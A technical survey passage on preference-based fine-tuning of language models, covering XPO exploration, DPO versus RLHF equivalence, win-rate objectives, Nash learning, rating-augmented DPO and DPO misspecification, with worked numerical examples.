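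Active selection can only choose among the responses available, so annotators may never see an excellent response that is very unlikely under the policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls online DPO's sampling of pairs from its current policy passive exploration, and gives an example with two responses in which it fails. For small β, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best regularised value. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01.

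Their algorithm, XPO, changes the sampling and adds one term to the loss. In each round it

1. draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy;
2. asks an annotator to compare them and adds the record to the data;
3. chooses the next policy by minimising the summed DPO loss plus α × the sum of log π(ỹ | x) over all the responses ỹ drawn so far.

The extra term rewards the policy for giving less probability to what the reference policy usually produces. Suppose the reference policy gives B almost always and A once in a million responses. In the first round, both draws are almost certainly B, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy. The extra term shifts probability from B to A, so later rounds draw A and compare it with B. Training on those labels reinforces the shift if A is better and reverses it if A is worse. This is the principle of optimism,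 which treats an uncertain option as if it were good until the data show otherwise.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall in regularised value after T comparisons is at most proportional to

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_cov × log(size of the policy class) / T),

leaving out minor logarithmic factors. R is the reward range and V limits the size of the policies' implicit rewards. C_cov, the coverability, is the smallest coverage ratio that any single source of responses could achieve for all policies in the class. In the example with A and B, it is at most 2, because a source that gives each response half the time covers every policy. The reference policy's own ratio could be a million.

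The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss. Coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses, so for text the bound is useful only if the policies in the class overlap heavily.

The experiments are preliminary. After three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the same procedure without the extra term scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move such scores by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain.

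Some exploration bonuses have no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) examines bonuses that favour reward models with a high maximum regularised value, and proves that, with a KL penalty, adding such a bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The maximum is β log Z(x), which the reward model can raise by adding the same constant to every response's reward, without changing any gap between rewards. XPO avoids this problem because its extra term estimates the bonus with the average reward of the reference policy's responses fixed at zero. The bonus then equals −β times the average of log π(ỹ | x) over those responses, up to a constant.

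Another weakness of XPO is the factor e^(2R). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this factor to comparisons with a weak response. Suppose two responses have rewards of 6 and 5. Against a reference response with a reward of 0, they win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so telling them apart takes many labels. Against a response with a reward of 4, they win 88% and 73% of the time, so fewer labels are enough.

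Chen and colleagues therefore raise the standard of comparison in stages. In each stage, a fixed policy supplies the second response, and the policy learned in that stage supplies it in the next. Their bonus also favours a high predicted win rate against the second response instead of a high reward. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with the reward range, a question Xie and colleagues had left open. The method works for the same reason as splitting a gap of 6 into two steps of 3, except that training produces the intermediate responses.

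### Better preferred responses or worse rejected ones

Many developers build preference pairs by sampling several responses, scoring them and pairing the best with a poor one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality tiers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations. The table shows scores on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

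| Preferred / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the preferred response moved the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. A second experiment separated the quality of the preferred response from the quality gap between the two responses. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the preferred responses were identical.

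Best against high did slightly worse than best against worst, although the information calculation favours close pairs. That calculation assumes noisy votes, where the rate at which a response wins reveals the gap. Here the reward model's scores decided every label, so there was no such rate to learn from. The choice of pairs mainly changed which responses the policy learned to favour, which is a question of coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update to a response's implicit reward is roughly proportional to how often the response appears in the data, times the difference between its true win rate and the one the model predicts. DPO therefore does little to raise the implicit reward of a good response that rarely appears.

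DPO can learn almost nothing from the rejected responses. This happens when the preferred responses are fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy, and β is small. A small β gives every record a weight close to 0.5. The average of ∇ log π(y_l | x) over the policy's own responses is zero because its probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves only the gradient from the preferred responses, so DPO behaves like supervised fine-tuning on them. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues found scores of 37.6 for this form of DPO and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

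The experiments do not show that using good preferred responses reduces the total number of labels needed. Annotators first have to find the best of the five responses, which takes at least four comparisons even if they make no mistakes. The advice is most useful when a developer already has an easy way to get good responses, such as a stronger model.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

A developer can also ask for more information about each pair. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a rating gap s, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, treats s as the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V. For a record with implicit reward gap g, its loss is

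−log σ(g) + (s − g)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second pulls the implicit gap towards the rating, more strongly when V is small.

A rating carries information 1/V, however wide the reward gap between the responses. With V = 1, it carries as much information as 4 comparisons of tied responses, or 405 comparisons at a gap of 6. Ratings can therefore remove the exponential dependence on the reward range R. In the bound for ML-RDPO, the number of records needed is proportional to the smaller of R²e^R and R² + V, which are about 3,700 and 26 for R = 5 and V = 1. The advantage depends on the quality of the ratings. With V = 25, a rating carries only a fifth as much information as a comparison at a gap of 1.

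Their other main method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(g − (β/β₁)s).

A smaller β₁ gives more weight to the ratings. Viano and colleagues prove that, with the right β₁, the squared shortfall is bounded by a coverage factor times the smaller of DPO's estimation error and the mean squared error of the rating gaps. The guarantee is therefore no worse than DPO's, even when the ratings are bad. However, the right β₁ depends on both errors, which a developer does not know.

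Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With β₁ = 1/40, performance fell quickly as the share of swapped ratings rose, but with β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed. With unswapped UltraFeedback ratings, RDPO ranked first in three of six tests (three models on two benchmarks) and second or third in the others.

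ML-RDPO can also use records without ratings by leaving out the second term of the loss for those records. It did better than DPO on a Mistral model when only half the records had ratings. But it assumes that ratings and rewards share a scale, and a one-point difference on a ten-point form may not equal one unit of Bradley–Terry reward. A developer could estimate the conversion from pairs that have both preference labels and ratings before using the ratings on other data.

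## Fine-tuning as policy optimisation, and when the two views agree

On the policy-optimisation view, fine-tuning only has to improve the quality of a language model's responses, because users see the responses and not the reward. The reward is only a tool for improving them, so a developer who can improve them another way does not need a reward and can ignore whether comparisons identify one.

### Where each objective takes its average

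RLHF's objective, the regularised value, averages over responses drawn from the policy being trained, so the weight on each response changes as the policy changes. DPO's loss averages over the recorded pairs, with weights that don't depend on the policy.

Suppose annotators compare all three pairs of A, B and C equally often and without limit, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Both objectives then have the same best policy, but they can rank other policies differently.

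| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss | Expected reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.510 | 1.575 | 1.309 |
| Treats B and C alike | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.559 | 1.490 | 1.268 |
| Gives A too rarely | 0.50, 0.37, 0.13 | 0.536 | 1.370 | 1.251 |

The policy that treats B and C alike predicts the choices between them badly, and those make up a third of the records. This hardly affects users, who get A 66% of the time. The other policy gives A too rarely, but its gap between B and C is almost right. It therefore has a lower DPO loss, even though its users get worse responses. A developer who wants to release one of these two policies as it stands should take the first. One who wants reward estimates to reuse with another β has reason to take the second, because its gaps are closer to the true ones on average.

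Because reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own responses, it can hardly improve a response that the policy gives once in a million attempts. If each response has its own score, the effect of that score on the regularised value is proportional to the response's probability. The effect of a DPO record is not scaled by this probability, so DPO raises the score of a recorded good response just as strongly when the policy almost never gives it.

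### One projection or two

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes both methods geometrically, as projections. Projecting a target onto a class of models means picking the member closest to the target, with distance measured by the KL divergence. This divergence depends on the order of its arguments. A forward projection averages the log ratios over the target, and a reverse projection averages them over the member of the class.

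DPO makes one forward projection, from the comparisons to the policy class. It picks the policy whose implied preference rates are closest to those in the data, which is maximum likelihood. RLHF makes two projections:

1. a forward projection from the comparisons to the class of reward models, which is also maximum likelihood;
2. a reverse projection onto the policy class from π_r, the ideal policy for the fitted reward r.

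The second step is equivalent to ordinary RLHF training, because maximising the regularised value means finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from π_r. In the three-response example, the first projection gives rewards of (2, 1, 0) up to a shift, and the ideal policy for those rewards is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If the policy class contains that policy, the second projection leaves it unchanged.

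Training a reward model first cannot add information about what annotators prefer, because developers fit the reward model to the annotators' comparisons, and the reward model, not people, then scores the policy's samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nevertheless finds in experiments that this extra step helps, so the benefit must have another source.

### When the projections end at the same policy

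The paper proves two equivalence theorems. The first leaves out the reference policy and uses log π(y | x), the sum of the log probabilities of a response's tokens, as the reward that a policy expresses. It assumes that

- both methods use the same comparisons and the Bradley–Terry likelihood;
- both find the exact optimum at every stage;
- the reward models can express exactly the same reward functions as the policies;
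- the second stage of RLHF maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, with a weight of 1.

The two methods then have the same set of solutions. The first step of each method minimises the same loss over the same functions, so every best reward is log π for some best policy π. The ideal policy for that reward is proportional to exp(log π), which is π. Since π is in the policy class, the second projection returns π.

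The second theorem restores the reference policy, with β = 1, and compares RLHF with DPO. It keeps the assumptions about data, exact optimisation and matching classes, and adds a realisability condition. The policy class must contain every policy that minimises the DPO loss over all possible policies, and every policy that minimises the same loss without the reference policy. Otherwise, RLHF's result could lie outside the class, because its second stage multiplies the fitted probabilities by those of the reference policy and rescales them.

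The matching-class condition, read literally, rules out ordinary reward models, because the exponentials of their scores need not add up to 1 for each prompt. This is harmless, since the difference only shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount. Exact optimisation is a more serious assumption, because the likelihood may have no maximum when comparisons are one-sided.

The theorems do not require the comparisons to cover every response, because they equate sets of solutions. If nobody compares C with A or B, both sets contain policies that give C almost any probability. The theorems do not imply that a DPO run and an RLHF run will produce the same policy.

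### Why another theorem finds extra solutions

Xu and colleagues' theorem, discussed earlier, states that DPO has solutions RLHF cannot reach. This is compatible with the result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* because the two results assume different reward classes. In Xu's example, a DPO policy gives 90% of its probability to a response that the reference policy never gives. The implicit reward of that response is β log(0.9/0), which is infinite, and no reward model in Xu's class outputs an infinite score. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* assumes that the reward models can express whatever the policies can. Its proof also requires the reference policy to give a positive probability to every response that a solution uses, because it adds log π_ref to other log probabilities.

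DPO also has extra solutions if the developer limits the reward model but not the policy. Suppose annotators compare only A and B, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, and the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 2. A's score must be 1 above B's, so C's score can be at most 2 above B's and at most 2 below A's. RLHF's solutions therefore give C between 9.0% and 66.5% of the time, while DPO's solutions give C any share below 100%. If the developer applies the same limit to DPO's implicit reward gaps, the two ranges become equal.

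Methods with the same ideal policy can also behave differently in training. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, divides each log probability by the length of the response and adds a fixed target margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive its core from expected reward plus entropy, just as Rafailov's team derived DPO from the regularised value. SimPO often works well offline. But when Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models online to maximise reward plus entropy, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its supervised starting point, even at low learning rates. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy term, training was stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They suspect that the fixed dataset and margin, which the online version lacks, restrain SimPO. The comparison is loose because the derivation doesn't include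 length normalisation or the margin. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Online DPO can follow the regularised value

Online DPO takes its pairs from the current policy, which brings DPO's average closer to RLHF's. With a suitable sampler, its updates approximately follow the gradient of the regularised value.

Take a pair with a true reward gap g and an implicit gap ĝ. The regularised value's gradient pushes the two responses apart in proportion to the error g − ĝ, averaged over pairs drawn from the policy. DPO's gradient pushes in proportion to the error in the preference rate, σ(g) − σ(ĝ). When the error is small,

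σ(g) − σ(ĝ) ≈ p̂(1 − p̂) × (g − ĝ), where p̂ = σ(ĝ).

The updates therefore differ by the factor p̂(1 − p̂), which is the Fisher information of a comparison at the implicit reward gap. A sampler cancels this factor if it weights each pair's probability under the policy by 1/(p̂(1 − p̂)).

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses a sampler of this kind, called PILAF. It is the sampler that Shi, Zhou and Du used to speed up convergence, with the current policy π in place of uniform sampling. The paper credits a version of the result for gradients to Feng and colleagues and proves one for objectives. For each prompt, the online DPO loss has the same gradient as

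(2β/Z̃) × [−regularised value + (1/(4β)) × the average of ε × (g − ĝ)²],

where the average is over pairs drawn from π. Z̃ is the average of 1/(p̂(1 − p̂)) over the same pairs and sets the size of the step. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and no implicit gap is wrong by more than δ, then

|ε| ≤ δ / (6√3 × s(R + δ)), where s(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

For large z, s(z) is close to e^(−z), so the bound grows exponentially with the reward range. With δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.3 for R = 1, about 12 for R = 5 and about 1,750 for R = 10.

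At the start of training, a pair's implicit gap ĝ is 0 and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25. If the true gap is 1, DPO's push after the sampler's correction is (0.731 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.92, close to the ideal 1. If the true gap is 6, the push is 1.99, about a third of the ideal 6. The error can be much larger when the policy overestimates the gap. If the implicit gap is 6 but the responses are equally good, the corrected push is about −202 instead of −6. The paper therefore warns that online DPO may converge poorly or diverge when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

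The theorem shows that the two views nearly agree, but only when annotators judge the policy's own responses and the developer knows the true preference rate for each pair. It concerns the direction of training, not the number of labels. Because Z̃ differs between prompts, online DPO gives less weight than RLHF to prompts where the implicit rewards are far apart.

### Win rate as the objective

The policy view still has to say what makes one policy better than another. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that comparison data justify only one kind of answer, a win rate. They consider scores for a policy measured against a fixed source of rival responses, and impose two conditions:

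- if the prompt, the policy's response and the rival response are all fixed, the score must be an increasing function h of the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response;
- the score must be linear, so that a policy that follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time gets 0.3 times the first one's score plus 0.7 times the second's, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of rivals.

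They prove that every such score is the average of h(probability of winning) over prompts, the policy's responses and the rival responses. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy's win rate against the uniform reference policy is 61.7%.

Expected reward belongs to the same family. If h is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, h(probability of winning) is the reward gap, and the average gap is the policy's expected reward minus the rival's. For the optimal policy this is 0.575. RLHF therefore maximises a form of win rate, minus the KL penalty. Because of the penalty, the choice of h greatly affects the best policy. With β = 1, maximising the ordinary win rate gives (0.403, 0.329, 0.268), whereas maximising expected reward gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Without the penalty, the choice of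 h would make no difference under the Bradley–Terry model, because always giving the response with the highest reward maximises every version.

Much of the argument depends on the linearity condition, which a developer may have reasons to reject. Suppose two responses to a request for a poem are equally good. Under a linear score, a policy that always gives the same one scores the same as a policy that alternates, although users who ask twice may want variety. A linear score also cannot give extra weight to the prompts that the policy handles worst. The KL penalty isn't linear either, so the regularised value doesn't meet the condition. Zhang and Ranganath regard the penalty as protection against errors in the estimated preferences, but developers also use it for other reasons.

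### DPO's loss does not track the win rate

A policy with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate. Of the policies in the first table, the one that gives A too rarely has a lower loss than the one that treats B and C alike, but it wins 57.5% of comparisons with the reference policy, while the other wins 60.0%.

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons. First, offline pairs don't represent the policy's responses, so the loss can fall while probability moves to bad responses outside the data. Sampling from the policy fixes this. Second, even with that sampling, the loss rewards accurate predictions of annotators' choices rather than responses that win. In their counterexample, one response in each pair comes from the policy and the other from the reference policy, with exact preference rates and β = 1. Annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time.

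| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| First | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, although it wins less often and is further from the reference policy. A developer who cares only about win rate and closeness to the reference policy would prefer the second.

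All of this is consistent with the equivalence theorems. Zhang and Ranganath accept that DPO has the same ideal policy as RLHF, but they object that real training only produces policies short of the ideal. Their objection gives developers a reason to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of validation loss. Barla and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback support this, because the model with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

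Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses does worse in theory, because even its ideal policy is limited. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, when both responses in each pair come from the starting model, its ideal win rate against that model is

0.5 + 2 × the variance of the responses' average win rates,

averaged over prompts. In the three-response example, the average win rates are 0.704, 0.5 and 0.296, so supervised fine-tuning reaches 55.5% and no more, however much data it has. Always giving A would win 70.4% of the time. The formula also implies that a model whose responses are all about equally good gains almost nothing from this method.

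In practice, a better objective did not reliably produce a better model. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, using a trained judge in place of human annotators, and optimised several versions of the win rate with PPO. On OpenAssistant, ordinary RLHF won between 58% and 67% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β. When they replaced the fitted reward with the judge that would later score the results, the win rate fell to between 44% and 54%. Neither the choice of h nor β predicted success, but the final training loss did, although that correlation is only a rough guide because it pools losses measured on different scales. The fall in win rate with the true judge is hard to attribute to estimation error. It shows that the policy view relies on a strong assumption, that training can maximise the right objective.

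### Nash learning needs no reward

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. If a single reward explains all the annotators' choices, the response with the highest reward does best against every alternative. This may not hold when annotators disagree.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the rival adapt too. It sets up a game between two policies, each trained to maximise its win rate against the other, usually with a KL penalty on both. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can do better by changing alone. The method needs a model of how often annotators prefer one response to another, but that model can be any function of the two responses and doesn't have to be based on a difference between two scores.

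In the earlier example where majority preferences form a cycle, a policy that always gives one response loses two thirds of its comparisons with some other policy. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is for both policies to give each response a third of the time, since no policy can win more than half its comparisons against such a policy.

Nash learning and reward fitting can also disagree when there is no cycle. In the earlier population, 60% of annotators rank the responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so without a penalty the Nash policy always gives A. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, because B always beats C. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would therefore give B over 20 times as often as A. Which method to choose depends on what the developer values. A majority prefers A to either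 alternative, but 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

Zhang and Ranganath place Nash learning in a wider family of games, one for each choice of h. The standard game is zero-sum. They see no reason why this version should be the right one, since serving people's preferences is not inherently zero-sum. Developers who want to use the results elsewhere are also worse off without a reward, because the game yields a policy and a table of win rates, which need not combine into a single measure of how much better one response is than another.

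### The dispute over conditional equivalence

In their May 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's optimal policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one in every recorded pair. As shown earlier, the algebra behind DPO does not need that condition. They concede this in an appendix but maintain that the condition is necessary for the two objectives to agree. Whether it is necessary depends on the labels used in their proof.

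To show that the condition is necessary, they take a pair for which it fails, start from RLHF's optimal policy and shift some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. This lowers the DPO loss, so they conclude that RLHF's optimum is not DPO's. But their calculation includes only records in which the better response won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response sometimes wins, and the shift raises the loss on those records.

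In the earlier case, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and β = 1. The optimal policy produces C more often than A, so the condition fails for that pair. Their step might raise the implicit gap between A and C from its correct value of 2 to 2.5. The loss on a record that A won then falls from 0.127 to 0.079, and the loss on a record that C won rises from 2.127 to 2.579. If A wins 88.1% of the records, as the model predicts, the average loss rises from 0.365 to 0.377. With true preference probabilities, the step therefore increases DPO's loss, and RLHF's optimum remains DPO's optimum.

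The numbers are the same with a uniform reference policy, under which the optimal policy gives A far more often than C and the condition holds. The loss depends only on the implicit gap, so one-sided labels push that gap past 2 in either case. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the condition holds or fails. The problem it identifies is the known one of separation, where a response with no losses has no finite estimate.

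The other half of the proof, which argues that the condition is sufficient, uses true preference probabilities to show that the optimal policy reproduces the annotators' choice rates and so minimises the DPO loss. This step holds whichever response the policy favours. The theorem appears to depend on the reference policy only because the two halves of its proof use different data. The comparison between RLHF and DPO is also uneven, because the proof uses the true reward for RLHF but one-sided labels for DPO. A reward model trained on the same labels would have no finite estimate either.

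The paper does describe something common in practice. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The exact figure depends on the scale of the scores they used as rewards. The average score gap divided by β was only 0.20, which makes the average gap 0.02. Annotators would choose almost at random between responses with rewards that close, so the scores are probably not in Bradley–Terry units. But even with realistic gaps, the optimal policy would still favour the rejected response in many pairs, because the log ratios under the reference policy varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about 47.

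Developers who dislike that outcome can change the objective. Yang and colleagues' method, constrained preference optimisation, adds a reward for giving preferred responses higher probabilities than rejected ones. It scored 32.6 on Arena-Hard, against 28.9 for DPO. The advantage was larger when they first trained the reference policy to imitate rejected responses from 20% of the data. In that test, their method scored 27.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2. These results suggest that the new objective can be more useful than the old one when the reference policy is poor. The experiments include no RLHF model, so they are not evidence that DPO departs from RLHF.

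### What each view can miss

Estimation is the right framework for deciding what to ask annotators. It can show whether more comparisons of the same kind would settle a question, how many labels are needed to resolve a gap, and whether a fitted reward will still be valid with a new β or reference policy. It doesn't detect when an optimiser fails to find the best policy for an accurate reward, which seems to have happened in Zhang and Ranganath's runs with the true judge. An average error over recorded pairs also doesn't show whether the errors occur on responses that users will see.

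The policy view focuses on those responses, and it can work without a reward when no single reward fits the preferences. But it needs scores for the policy's responses, which developers usually get from a model fitted to comparisons. If that model overrates a response, the measured objective rises as the policy gives the response more often, and scoring more samples with the same model will not reveal the mistake. A developer who looks only at the objective cannot tell whether a disappointing policy needs more training or more comparisons.

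A policy can also pass every test of its behaviour while the reward behind it is wrong. The earlier reward model that swapped the scores of B and C does almost no harm at β = 0.1. But if a developer later reuses it at β = 1 to get more varied responses, the resulting policy will be noticeably worse than the one the true reward would give. Tests of the first policy's responses would rarely have included B or C, but a few dozen comparisons of B with C would probably have exposed the error.

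## When the language model cannot represent the reward

More comparisons can expose an error in a reward, but training on them corrects the error only if the model can represent the correct reward. Many of the results so far assume that it can, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* drops this assumption and shows that DPO can then make a model worse, even with unlimited comparisons from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

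### The nearest reward the model can express

Each setting of a network's parameters gives one policy, and each policy has one implicit reward. A network with d parameters can therefore produce at most a d-dimensional surface of implicit rewards, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. Eight billion parameters is far fewer than the number of possible ten-token responses to a single prompt, which is about 10^47. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every class of rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, but there may be no setting of the parameters that produces the corresponding policy.

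If the true reward is off the surface, DPO settles on a substitute. For a compared pair, let p be the true preference rate and q the rate that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited comparisons, the average DPO loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p ‖ q) + a term that depends only on p.

Training can't change the last term, so DPO minimises

the sum over all pairs of (number of comparisons of the pair) × KL(p ‖ q).

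DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of rewards the policy can express, with weights set by the comparison counts. Pukdee and colleagues derived the same formula for annotators who share no reward. Here the annotators do share a reward, but the policy cannot express it. As in their setting, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which pair DPO fits better.

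### An example with one parameter

Suppose a prompt has three responses, numbered 1 to 3, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Response 2 is short, response 3 is of medium length and response 1 is long. Training can only change how much the model favours length, through a single parameter θ:

π is proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response with probability 1/3. With β = 2, the implicit rewards are (2θ, −2θ, 0) up to a shift. The true gap between responses 1 and 3 is 1, which requires θ = 1/2. The true gap between responses 1 and 2 is −1, which requires θ = −1/4, so no θ can match both gaps.

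The table shows where DPO ends up with unlimited comparisons, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

| Comparisons | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only 1 with 3 | 0.50 | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 | 0.879 | 0.722 |
| Five sixths 1 with 3, the rest split equally | 0.20 | 0.402, 0.269, 0.329 | 0.940 | 0.914 |
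| Every pair equally often | −0.21 | 0.265, 0.406, 0.328 | 1.078 | 1.048 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.25 | 0.254, 0.419, 0.326 | 1.093 | 1.052 |
| Only 2 with 3 | −1.00 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 1.421 | 0.888 |
| Best possible θ | −0.33 | 0.230, 0.448, 0.321 | 1.127 | 1.055 |

If annotators compare only the long and medium responses, they correctly prefer the long one. The model learns to favour length, and the probability of the best response, which is short, falls from 33% to 19%. If they compare only the long and short responses, the model learns to favour short responses and improves. Comparing only the short and medium responses gives the highest expected reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference policy that its regularised value falls below 1.

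Leaving out pairs simplifies the arithmetic, but the failure also occurs when every pair is included. In the row with five sixths of the comparisons on one pair, annotators compare every pair an unlimited number of times, and an unrestricted policy would recover every reward gap. The restricted policy still ranks the best response last. It moves in the wrong direction whenever comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the data and the rest are split equally.

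Poor coverage isn't the cause either. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so no policy can make a response more than three times as probable as it is under the reference policy. This satisfies the broad coverage condition that Song and colleagues considered for DPO, which the paper concludes is not sufficient. The failure also differs from likelihood displacement, because even the policy that exactly minimises the loss ranks the responses wrongly, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

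RLHF instead first fits a reward model to the same data, with a free score for each response. Given unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, in any proportions, it learns the correct reward gaps, and the second stage then chooses θ = −0.33. With a correct reward and exact optimisation, RLHF can't lower the expected reward below the reference policy's, because the reference policy is always one of its candidates.

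In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, Gopalan (2025) warns that these failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data. A developer therefore cannot predict them from the model alone.

### RLHF close to the reference policy

When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference policy, and two approximations make it easy to find. A small change Δ in a parameter changes the expected reward by about gΔ, where g is the slope of the expected reward. It raises the KL divergence by about FΔ²/2, where F is the average squared slope of log π(y | x) over the reference policy's responses. The regularised value therefore changes by

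gΔ − βFΔ²/2,

which is largest at Δ = g/(βF). With many parameters, F becomes a matrix and the best change is (1/β) F⁻¹g. This is a natural gradient step. It follows the slope of the expected reward but moves less in directions that change the policy's behaviour a lot.

In the example, the slopes of the three log probabilities at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0. This gives F = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3 and g = (1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 0)/3 = −1/3. With β = 2, the step is −0.25, compared with the exact optimum of −0.33.

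This step has the same equation as a least-squares fit that finds the reward on the (locally flat) surface closest to the true reward, weighting each response's squared error by its probability under the reference policy. So near the reference policy, RLHF and DPO both project the true reward onto the same surface, but RLHF takes its weights from the reference policy and DPO takes them from the comparison counts.

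The two sets of weights roughly agree if annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small. In the example, drawing pairs this way means comparing every pair equally often. DPO then reaches −0.21, and its regularised value is only 0.007 below the best. The paper's general set-up assumes that pairs come from the reference policy, but a uniform reference policy would not produce the lopsided counts in its example. The reversal is therefore a greater concern when other models wrote the responses, or when someone selected the pairs, than in the standard DPO procedure.

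### Rewards that lead to the same restricted policy

The natural gradient step depends on the reward only through g. In the example, response 3 has a slope of zero, so its reward has no effect on g. Rewards of (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −10) all give a step of −0.25. These three rewards would change an unrestricted policy in very different ways, but they have the same effect on the restricted one, at least near the reference policy.

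In general, adding an amount δ(x, y) to each reward leaves the step unchanged if

the average of δ(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y | x) = 0,

where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses. AuxDPO, the paper's modification of DPO, makes use of these harmless changes. It gives every response its own adjustable offset δ and trains the offsets together with the policy. The loss for a record becomes

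−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)),

and the offsets must satisfy the condition above. They can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, without changing the policy it should learn.

In the example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, so the predicted gap between them is still 4θ, which is correct only when θ = −0.25. Setting their shared offset to 1.5 and response 3's offset to 0 then makes the other two gaps correct. Because the model now fits every pair exactly, the comparison counts no longer affect the estimate of θ.

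AuxDPO's offsets correct for lopsided comparison counts, but the method still needs comparisons that link all the responses. If annotators compare only responses 1 and 3, the loss requires only that 2θ plus the difference between their offsets equals 1. Any θ can satisfy this, including 0.5 and −0.25.

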